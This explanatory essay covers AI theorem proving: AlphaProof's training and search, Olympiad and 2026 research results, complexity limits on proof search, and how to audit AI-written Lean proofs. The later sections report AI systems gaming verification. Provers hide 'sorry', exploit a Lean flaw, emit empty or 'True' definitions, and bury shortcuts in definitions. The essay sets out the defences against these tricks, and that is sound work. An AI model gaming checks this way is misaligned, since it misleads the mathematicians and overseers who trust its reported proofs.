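Their paper describes AlphaProof, the clearest example of a theorem-proving system modeled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero started from random play, but AlphaProof's developers first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from code and mathematics. They then trained it to imitate human proofs, using about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic someone had used on it.

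The developers next needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so they trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had formalised by hand. The model turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements by producing many translations of each. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly. The mistakes did limited harm, since a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

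AlphaProof treats a proof as a game. The position is the list of current goals and assumptions that Lean displays, and a move is a tactic. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a position that is four tactics from a finished proof is worth −4. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that need three and seven further tactics, AlphaProof values the position at −7, counting only the longer part, rather than −10. This scoring favors dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

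At each position the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √N ÷ (n + 1)

Q is close to 1 if the tactic seems to leave the proof nearly complete, and shrinks as the estimated remaining distance grows. π is the weight the network gives the tactic, up to a rescaling. N counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this position, and n counts how often it has tried this one. A rarely tried tactic therefore gets a bonus, which fades as n grows and whose size is controlled by c. When the search keeps returning to a position, AlphaProof uses the network to generate more tactics there, since there are infinitely many possible tactics.

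During training, a scheduling program assigned the 80 million statements to AlphaProof, choosing at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The program favoured statements that AlphaProof had not yet tried or solved only some of the time, and gave more computation to those AlphaProof had recently failed on. AlphaProof added every proof and disproof it found to its training examples and discarded its failed attempts. Its network learned to predict which tactics had worked and how many steps remained. As training went on, AlphaProof needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps.

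For the hardest problems, a copy of AlphaProof trains further on the problem itself and hundreds of thousands of variants. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements, and then writes variants of the best ones. George Pólya recommended a similar method to students in *How to Solve It*.

The table shows the share of problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is an American contest for undergraduates.

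| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems (258, no geometry) | Putnam problems (189) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants clearly helped, but the longest run used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variants and how much from the extra computation.

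At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaProof then proved all three algebra and number theory problems, including the hardest, but solved neither of the combinatorics problems. It trained for two to three days on each problem it solved, while the students had nine hours for the whole contest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. No AI system had reached medal standard before.

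### Splitting a theorem into parts

Another way to get useful scores from a hard theorem is to divide it into subgoals. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and a system proves each of them in one attempt in ten. If it has to write the whole proof at once, and its chances on the lemmas are independent, it succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. If it can work on the lemmas separately and keep each proof that passes, it needs about 50 attempts on average. Every lemma it proves is also a new training example.

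Lean suits this method because a writer can put `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. Lean can then confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes systems that get a reward only for a whole proof from those that get rewards for steps along the way. It places DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in the second group. In this system, one model drafts a plan and turns it into Lean subgoals, and a smaller model tries to prove them.

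AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system, applies the idea to open problems. According to *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), language models write and revise proof sketches in Lean and call AlphaProof on the subgoals, while other models rate the sketches to decide which are worth developing. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%) from a list of Paul Erdős's questions, and 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. This was a considerable advance, since AlphaProof had been a contest solver two years earlier, but the method still failed on more than 90% of each set.

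Somebody still has to choose good subgoals, and the kernel is little help because it can certify a lemma that has nothing to do with the theorem. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that take on more and more side problems, which they call "goal drift". Their system, LeanMarathon, records which lemmas depend on which and uses separate AI agents to plan, review, prove and repair. It formalised seven theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total, after a commercial system with a single agent had failed on both papers. This shows that subgoals help with long formalisations, but LeanMarathon had existing proofs to follow, so the result doesn't tell us how well AI can choose subgoals for an unsolved problem.

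### How well the premises hold

A program can score any attempt at a proof, but on hard problems nearly all the scores are the same. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trained a model only on problems that the model had solved in between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts. The training method compares a batch of attempts at the same statement and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. A famous conjecture is therefore useless as a training problem at first. A system can learn from it only through easier problems that lead towards it, and nobody can guarantee that a suitable sequence exists.

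A computer can generate endless trivial problems, but the supply of useful practice problems is limited. AlphaProof's 80 million formal statements all came from about a million problems in ordinary language. Translating them took about 100,000 TPU-days, and training AlphaProof to solve them took another 80,000. A shortage of good problems may partly explain AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics. In the Olympiad test, the translator translated 81% of algebra problems correctly but only 33% of combinatorics problems. AlphaProof itself, with its largest computing budget, solved 73% of past Olympiad problems in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. Combinatorics may simply be harder for both systems, but these results are also what one would expect if poor practice problems limited AlphaProof's progress.

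AlphaProof needed human examples to get started, and few existed. The Mathlib examples contained about five million tokens of tactics, compared with the 300 billion tokens of AlphaProof's general training. Gabriel Poesia at Stanford has tried to do without human proofs. His system Peano starts with a small set of permitted steps and turns patterns it finds in its own solutions into new tactics. It learned some rules of algebra this way, but Marblestone warns that a system that has to invent so much for itself may get stuck.

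An AI system can need human examples without being limited by them. The original AlphaGo learned from human games and still beat Lee Sedol. *From Solvers to Research* describes a similar early case in formal mathematics. GPT-f, a 2020 OpenAI language model that wrote proofs in the formal language Metamath, found 23 proofs that were shorter than the existing ones and were accepted into the main Metamath library. These were small improvements to known results, but the model had no human examples showing how to make them.

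A deeper limit is that a checker can reward a correct proof but not a fruitful definition or an interesting conjecture. Hubert and colleagues write that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts, and that research also requires adding new ones. The argument therefore supports a forecast about proving statements already written down, but it gives little reason to expect the same progress in posing problems and building theories.

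### Gold medals without a proof checker

In December 2024 Yang and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that training on ordinary mathematical prose would work beyond school level. Advanced problems with written solutions are scarce, and nobody had a reliable way to grade a prose proof automatically. Many school contest problems have numerical answers, which a program can compare with the correct ones. But a research problem usually calls for a proof, and language models are good at producing false proofs that look right. Having models check their own reasoning had given mixed results.

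Seven months later, two AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad, both for proofs in prose. OpenAI used a general-purpose model with no access to Lean or any other tool, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's entry of the previous year, AlphaProof, needed experts to translate the problems and took days to solve them, while its winning system, Gemini, read the official problems and finished within the students' time limit.

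The most serious objection to the argument from automatic checking is that a model may be able to learn to prove theorems from prose. If it can, the proof checker might be convenient but unnecessary, and there is much less reason to single out formal mathematics. The objection does not refute any of the premises, because they require only that a proof checker be enough for a system to learn from.

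The strength of the objection depends on what replaced the kernel in training, and the companies disclosed little about that. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, described the method to Scientific American only as reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and penalises bad. His colleague Sheryl Hsu credited general techniques for grading outputs "that aren't single answers" and for working on hard problems for a long time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that it had not trained the model specifically on Olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart mention new reinforcement learning techniques that use "theorem-proving data". They also mention a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems in the model's instructions. They do not say whether any of the data was formal. A model that did not use Lean in the contest may still have been trained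 on the results of Lean's checks.

If the training instead relied on an automatic grader that read proofs in prose, the premise about scoring would hold only in a weaker form, because the grader would sometimes be wrong. But such a grader can use the whole mathematical literature, and the prover does not have to spell out routine steps or wait for Mathlib to include the right definitions. In 2024 Mathlib had too little geometry even to state many Olympiad problems, which is why Google DeepMind needed AlphaGeometry.

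The disadvantage is that a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. If an argument with a well-hidden gap gets full marks, training makes such arguments more common. That risk was small enough at the Olympiad, where proofs run to a few pages and human markers had the final word. It grows with the length of the proof, because a single missed error makes the result worthless. A kernel, by contrast, applies the same rules to every line, however long the proof is.

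### The return of formal checking in 2026

The results of 2026 fit this picture. In May, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by hand. In August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model first found the arguments, and people prepared manuscripts with its help. The model then formalised each argument in Lean, so the formal proof certified an argument that already existed.

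By November the certificate had become indispensable. Torres reports that Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No team of referees could check that many. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) writes that autoformalisation began to work in earnest in 2026 and was one of the main reasons the year's results came so quickly. A model's prose reasoning can now be translated into Lean automatically and checked.

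Inexpensive translation into Lean also makes the checker useful as a filter. A model that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is of little use to a mathematician who has to read all hundred. If a program can translate the attempts and Lean rejects the bad ones, the mathematician needs to read only the one that passes, and the company can run as many attempts as it can afford. AlphaProof Nexus filters its candidates this way. The model need not have learned anything from Lean, so the method also works for systems that learned mathematics from prose.

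There is less public evidence about formal proof as a training signal for the strongest models. AlphaProof, *Leanabell-Prover* and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 show that this kind of training works, and their developers published the methods. OpenAI's August announcement gives the cost of finding the solutions and links to the Lean proofs, but does not describe how the company trained the model. The model's ability to write long Lean proofs suggests that its training included a good deal of Lean code, but does not show that it practised on millions of problems with Lean checking its answers. The Riemann proof cannot settle this either, because an expert steered the work for months.

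Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in November 2025, so more details about how the 2026 models were trained may also come out later. If those models learned mainly from Lean accepting or rejecting their proofs, their results are direct evidence for the argument from automatic checking. If they learned mainly from graded prose, the outcome is still what the argument predicts, but the kernel contributed less to it than the argument implies.

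## How large the search for a proof is

However an AI system learned to prove theorems, it has to find each new proof among an enormous number of texts that prove nothing. This search is finite, like the search in chess, only if someone sets a maximum proof length in advance. Even then, the size of the search is a poor guide to how hard the problem is.

### What is finite and what is not

A formal language has a finite alphabet, so there are finitely many texts of any given length. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 100ⁿ texts of length n, or 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of length 1,000. A program could in principle check them all and report whether any proves a given statement.

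Without a limit on length, the search for a proof may never end, and Church and Turing's result means that no program can always determine whether it will end. Nor can any program calculate from a statement how long its shortest proof might be, because one could then check every text up to that length and find out whether a proof exists. A short statement may therefore have only extremely long proofs, and no general method can distinguish such a statement from one with no proof. Searching for a disproof at the same time does not always help, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

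Even when the length of a proof is limited, the unit of length matters. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) showed that in one standard system of logic, no program can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most k lines. A line can be any length, so infinitely many texts have k lines.

Kurt Gödel asked about the finite version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss (2021) reproduces in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Gödel wanted to know how quickly the best possible machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The mathematician would pick n so large that, if the machine found nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". Gödel thought such a machine entirely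 possible, because mathematicians already knew shortcuts of that size for other problems. He also asked whether there was one for testing whether a number is prime, and one was later found.

Nobody knows how long the search for a proof has to take. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's claim that the time needed to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n must grow at least in proportion to n. Exhaustive search takes far longer than that. The same paper proves that the problem is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether anything like Gödel's machine can exist therefore depends on the open question of whether P equals NP, and most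 computer scientists expect that it can't. *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, by Aaronson, argues that the hypothesis that P≠NP has passed severe tests, since theorem proving is only one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems.

### Counting the possibilities

Dividing a theorem into lemmas or trying fewer tactics at each step can shrink the search for a proof. Suppose a proof takes 40 tactics and 50 are worth trying at each step. There are then 50⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁸. If someone has already divided the theorem into four independent lemmas of 10 steps each, a program can search for each proof separately. The numbers of sequences then add up instead of multiplying, for a total of 4 × 50¹⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. If the theorem is undivided but a trained network narrows each choice to two tactics, 2⁴⁰ sequences remain, or about 10¹². The table also gives the time needed to try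 them all at a million sequences a second.

| | 50 tactics per step | 2 tactics per step |
|---|---|---|
| One proof of 40 steps | 10⁶⁸ (3 × 10⁵⁴ years) | 10¹² (13 days) |
| Four lemmas of 10 steps | 4 × 10¹⁷ (12,000 years) | 4,096 (0.004 seconds) |

Both savings depend on work that the table leaves out. Somebody has to find the right four lemmas, which may be harder than proving them. The network also has to keep the tactic that the proof needs at every step. If it does so 95% of the time at each step, it keeps the whole 40-step proof only about 13% of the time, although a different proof may survive. The figure of 50 is also an idealisation. A tactic such as `refine` accepts any expression, so there are infinitely many possible moves and something has to select the 50.

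Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, which is about the number of possible sequences for a 100-step proof and far more than the number for the 40-step proof, though positions and sequences are different things to count. Neither count reflects the patterns that let a player or a prover ignore most of the possibilities. The product of two 100-digit numbers could be any of roughly 10²⁰⁰ numbers, yet a schoolchild can find it by long multiplication. Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof even though, if each of its 17 million lines counts as one choice among 50, the number of possible sequences has about 29 million digits.

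*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes a case from combinatorics, the search for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points chosen from a grid three points wide in every direction, with no three on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions there are more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ sets to consider. Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses a language model to write short programs that build cap sets. After about 2.5 million tries, it found one with 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

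Nobody has a good way to measure how much structure of this kind mathematics contains. In *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, Azerbayev (2022) expected the search for proofs of interesting theorems to be far more complex than Go, but did not rule out that it might be far simpler.

### What lemmas save

In principle, proofs don't need lemmas. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every lemma from a proof in the standard systems of logic, roughly by copying the lemma's proof into each place that uses it. Apart from substitutions, every formula in the resulting proof is part of the statement to be proved or of the assumptions, so a program searching for such a proof never has to invent a formula.

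Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that, in the worst case, removing the lemmas makes the length of proofs grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (2012) proves that the height of the tower can nearly equal the depth of the original proof, a measure of how deeply its formulas are nested. A tower of five 2s, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), is a number with almost 20,000 digits.

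*Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022) quotes an example that the logician Harvey Friedman gave on a mailing list. Suppose 0 has some property, and whenever a number has the property, so does the next one. Then an exponential tower of eight 2s has it too. Friedman says that proving this takes about 10 pages with lemmas, and that a proof without them would not fit into the solar system.

The short proof uses a standard trick. A number x is called "good" if adding 2ˣ to any number with the property gives another number with the property. Then 0 is good, because adding 2⁰ gives the next number. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice. Goodness therefore passes from each number to the next, as the original property does. If x is good, 2ˣ has the original property, because it is 0 + 2ˣ. This lemma adds one exponential, and repeating the argument with goodness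 in place of the original property adds another. Eight rounds reach Friedman's number. The theorem does not mention goodness, so a program that considered only parts of the theorem would never find this proof.

Gödel had discovered a related effect in 1936. Stronger axioms can drastically shorten the proofs of old theorems, as well as prove new ones. An example is the statement "Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement in fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the usual system of axioms for the natural numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement were false, Peano arithmetic would prove it, and so would prove a falsehood. The statement is therefore true, provided the axioms are sound. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every text of fewer than a googolplex symbols, but such a proof needs at least a googolplex symbols itself. Adding the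 axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns an argument much like the one above into a short proof.

Gödel's speed-up theorem covers a series of formal systems, each stronger than the last. For theorems provable in two consecutive systems, no computable function of proof length in the stronger system gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof in the weaker one. The length of the shortest proof therefore depends on which axioms a prover may use, as well as on the theorem. Buss notes that Gödel never published a proof of the speed-up theorem, and that later logicians supplied one.

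Most existing formal proofs are far from these extremes. Aryal measured the proofs in Mathlib and in a sample of OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Some of Mathlib's proofs would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger without their intermediate claims, but overall those claims shorten its proofs by only 36%. Authors use 74% of the claims exactly once, which saves no length. Theorems cited from elsewhere save more, although writing out a project's own lemmas in full would only about double the size of the median Mathlib project.

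A lemma can make a proof much easier to find without making it shorter. The four lemmas in the earlier calculation leave the proof 40 steps long, but they reduce the number of sequences to search by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. So lemmas could be essential to the search even though they save only a modest amount of length in Mathlib.

### The argument that proofs will stay hard to find

Dean and Naibo argue that finding proofs will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. They build on arguments that James Lighthill and Michael Rabin made in the 1970s, when early hopes for automated theorem proving had faded. Their argument has three premises:

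1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the computational complexity of deciding which statements have proofs accurately measures how difficult that is.
2. This complexity is very high.
3. If a problem has such high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will be able to solve arbitrary cases of it.

They conclude that AI will not make finding proofs substantially less difficult.

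The second premise rests partly on undecidability, but it also holds in some areas where a program can decide every statement. One is Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. Michael Fischer and Rabin proved that any program for deciding its statements needs more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps for some statements of n symbols, where c is a fixed positive number. Rabin concluded that even short statements may have no proof of a practical length. In support of the third premise, Dean and Naibo point out that AI chips do many calculations at once, but only a fixed number, so they cannot keep up with this kind of growth.

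Computers had settled some open questions by 2024, so Dean and Naibo examine three successes: the Robbins conjecture, cap sets and a 2016 result about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c². Anyone who colours each number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue will produce a triple that is all one colour. A program proved this by ruling out every way to avoid such a triple, and the record of its work fills more than 200 terabytes.

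Dean and Naibo argue that in all three cases the program used brute force, generating candidates and testing them without regard to their mathematical content. The statements also had a simple logical form, "there is a number such that ...", which a single example can prove. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the form "for every number ...", which one counterexample would refute but no collection of examples can prove. Dean and Naibo therefore expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

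Buss uses some of the same ideas to argue in the opposite direction, from the premise that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, to the conclusion that Gödel's fast machine cannot exist. This argument can't show that mathematics will stay hard for machines, because it assumes so. If mathematics turns out to be easier for AI than expected, Buss's premise becomes less plausible.

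### Why interesting theorems may be easier

The most doubtful part of Dean and Naibo's argument is the claim that computational complexity accurately measures the difficulty of mathematics. Undecidability means only that every program fails on some statements, and mathematicians may never have any reason to ask about those. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously and give an example that supports it. Numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have long had a special primality test that is much easier than testing numbers in general. They write that mathematicians lack a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements people are likely to formulate or find important. They know of no systematic attempt to develop one.

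The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers has made this the starting point of a research programme. Azerbayev summarises the task as explaining why people can find the proofs mathematicians look for, which are only those of statements that are interesting and have a satisfying proof. Part of the answer is that people choose which statements to try to prove. Gowers (2023) writes that mathematicians have to judge which statements are likely to be true, which probably have easy proofs and which would have interesting consequences. In the abstract of a talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (Gowers, 2017), he predicted that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades".

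Experience with other NP-hard problems also supports the objection. Aaronson observes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that the cases people meet in real life often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easy. He adds that people often drop a line of thought long before it leads to a hard case, usually without noticing. This could make mathematics look easier than it is, because the abandoned questions never reach a list of open problems.

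Complexity results also apply to every method of computation, so they give people no advantage over machines unless human minds can do something no computer can. A machine can be far better than people at a task that neither can do in general. For chess on boards of unlimited size, deciding who wins from a given position provably takes exponential time, but programs beat every human player on the ordinary board.

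Gowers hoped to turn his findings into explicit rules for a theorem-proving program. Azerbayev predicted in 2022 that this would fail because the rules would be too complicated for anyone to write down, as they had been for vision, language and Go, so a program would have to learn them. The successful systems of 2026 did learn how to prove theorems, which supports his prediction. Training reduces the number of tactics worth trying, as the trained network did in the earlier calculation. Adding a theorem to Mathlib also shortens later searches, because provers can use the theorem without searching for its proof again. Neither training nor a larger library changes the worst case, but both can greatly reduce the work that an ordinary theorem requires.

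### What the results of 2026 refute

Dean and Naibo wrote that it would be "highly germane" to their argument if automated methods had already resolved a longstanding open question, but they knew of no high-profile example at the time. Their list of such questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. AI systems played a major part in solving both in 2026, if one counts the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem discussed earlier.

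These results show that AI can prove more than statements that one example can establish, contrary to expectation. Most of OpenAI's October results were arguments about infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis concerns every number, but the claim that it has a proof in Lean is a "there is" statement, which one formal proof was enough to establish. Dean and Naibo had noticed that general statements could be recast this way, but they thought this had limited significance because they doubted that theorem provers could find proofs of such difficult statements.

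Brute force does not describe the new results well either. Dean and Naibo contrast it with methods people have used on famous problems, such as reasoning by analogy and borrowing concepts from distant fields. The Riemann proof uses both, carrying over an argument about polynomials and using theta lifts in place of differentiation. Alpöge supplied some of those ideas, so this proof alone is weak evidence about what AI can do without an expert. But most of OpenAI's October proofs needed only a single prompt. All this could be called generating and testing only in a sense broad enough to include what human mathematicians do.

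Success with particular problems can't overturn the theorems about undecidability, NP-completeness and proof length. The solved problems are also necessarily ones whose proofs were within reach. OpenAI's model made no progress on about 91% of the problems it tried in October. Some of those statements may have no proof, or only impossibly long ones, while others may have ordinary proofs that the model missed. Gödel's machine could help distinguish these cases, because it would also report when a statement had no proof of up to n symbols. Current AI systems can't do that for proofs of any interesting length, so when one fails to solve a problem, mathematicians still don't know whether a short proof exists.

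## What a successful check establishes

OpenAI attached Lean code to about 45% of its 722 October manuscripts, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code alone. Kevin Buzzard describes two common reactions to such releases in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Some people conclude that a paper with Lean code must be correct. Others reply that Lean has had faults and that AI systems cheat when cheating pays, so the check means little. Buzzard thinks the truth is subtler and gives four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially code that an AI system wrote:

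1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a fault in the kernel?

Buzzard published the list eight days before the Riemann proof came out, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it to check that proof.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With different names, it reads:

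```
def LooksLikeFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a definition only has to make sense. Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and Lean reports no error.

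Lean's conventions make such slips easy. Every function in Lean has a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave that value undefined. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, points out that Lean defines 0/0 as 0. Lean also accepts a proof that the real number 12 raised to the power 1/7 equals 1, because it treats 1/7 as a division of natural numbers and rounds it down to 0. A user who meant the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43, would get no warning.

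The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement, which was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof. The comments translate it line by line:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
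    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes clauses from the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and proves the consequences in Lean. Without the clause that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at each of those numbers (the trivial zeros) and their real parts are not 1/2.

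Removing the clause `s ≠ 1` changes nothing, but only because of the value Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1. The function has no value there, so Mathlib has to supply one. Its construction involves dividing by 1 − s, and because Lean takes 1/0 to be 0, the value at 1 comes out as about −0.977. Since that isn't zero, the hypothesis doesn't apply to s = 1 with or without the clause. If this arbitrary value had happened to be 0, the version without the clause would have been trivially false. David Loeffler left the clause out when he first announced the formal statement, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

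Alpöge's release also proves theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Two of them cover only zeros s with 0 < Re(s) < 1. Some of the functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so replacing the first `<` with `≤` would make both theorems false. Someone who wants to know what the release proves therefore has to read about twenty lines carefully, along with the Mathlib definitions behind them, but can leave the other 17 million lines to the kernel.

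Other statements take much more reading to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose proof Gorenstein declared finished too early. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In Buzzard's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition of one group on the list would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. But a successful proof can't rule out a mistake that makes a theorem trivially true.

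Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, describes a mistake of that sort. Miller directed an AI system that formalised a result from kinetic theory about the average behaviour of many interacting particles. A candidate counts as a solution if both sides of the equation agree when tested against every function in a class of test functions. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain that this class shrank during the work until it contained only the zero function. Every test then amounted to 0 = 0, so a key statement was true but established nothing about particles. The code compiled cleanly, and the mistake was found only because a person read the code.

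Such mismatches are fairly common. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that found hundreds of defects in the Lean problem sets researchers use to test AI systems, including statements with conditions that nothing can satisfy. *The Footprint Moved* reports that the operators of the site Artificial Wasteland used questions like Buzzard's to check their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

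Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the one in the paper's title. Buzzard counted about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who sees a Lean file next to a paper could easily assume that it proves the main theorem.

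### Does the code compile?

Compiling a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Schiller's *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports building the Riemann proof's 175,187 files without errors in 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof by the day after the release.

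A build can also succeed because there was almost nothing to check. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic formaliser whose first five outputs compiled but were all empty files. The developers then required at least one real declaration, and the system passed the new test by defining the concept in question as `True`.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a similar problem in a much larger project, in which AI agents translated a formally verified compiler into Lean. The project's main file imported none of the translated files, so a build that appeared to cover the whole project compiled only the main file. An audit also found that the translation had reduced 1,091 propositions to `True`. The team repaired both problems before relying on any further checks.

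### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem may have no proof even when every file compiles. *SorryDB* (2026), a collection of gaps that Lean users have marked with `sorry`, notes that Lean compiles this placeholder without an error. `sorry` uses a special axiom that can prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so it reveals any use of `sorry`.

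Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show why this command matters. They ran a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on Putnam contest problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. Combined with a search procedure, the model produced 44 proofs that compiled and passed the standard scan for `sorry`. The list of axioms showed that 19 of them depended on `sorry` anyway. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier reported that the model exploited a flaw in one version of Lean that sometimes kept Lean from reporting a missing proof.

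The result covers one small model on one set of problems. The search procedure may not be the cause, since the audit also rejected 8 proofs that the model wrote without it. But a training program that counted those 19 proofs as successes would have taught the model to cheat. The information needed to reject them was available in every case, but a check that stopped at compilation did not use it.

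Checking the list of axioms a proof uses does not catch a shortcut hidden in a definition, because the shortcut changes what the theorem means, not what its proof assumes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by hiding shortcuts in definitions.

Comparison tools address part of this problem. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib and puts `sorry` in place of the proof. The tool then checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement and that every name in the statement means the same thing in both places. A submission therefore can't pass if it makes the theorem easier by redefining the zeta function in one of its thousands of files.

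For the Riemann hypothesis, members of the community wrote the separate file, and two independently written tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms behind the release's five main theorems. These axioms are the three standard ones that Mathlib uses throughout.

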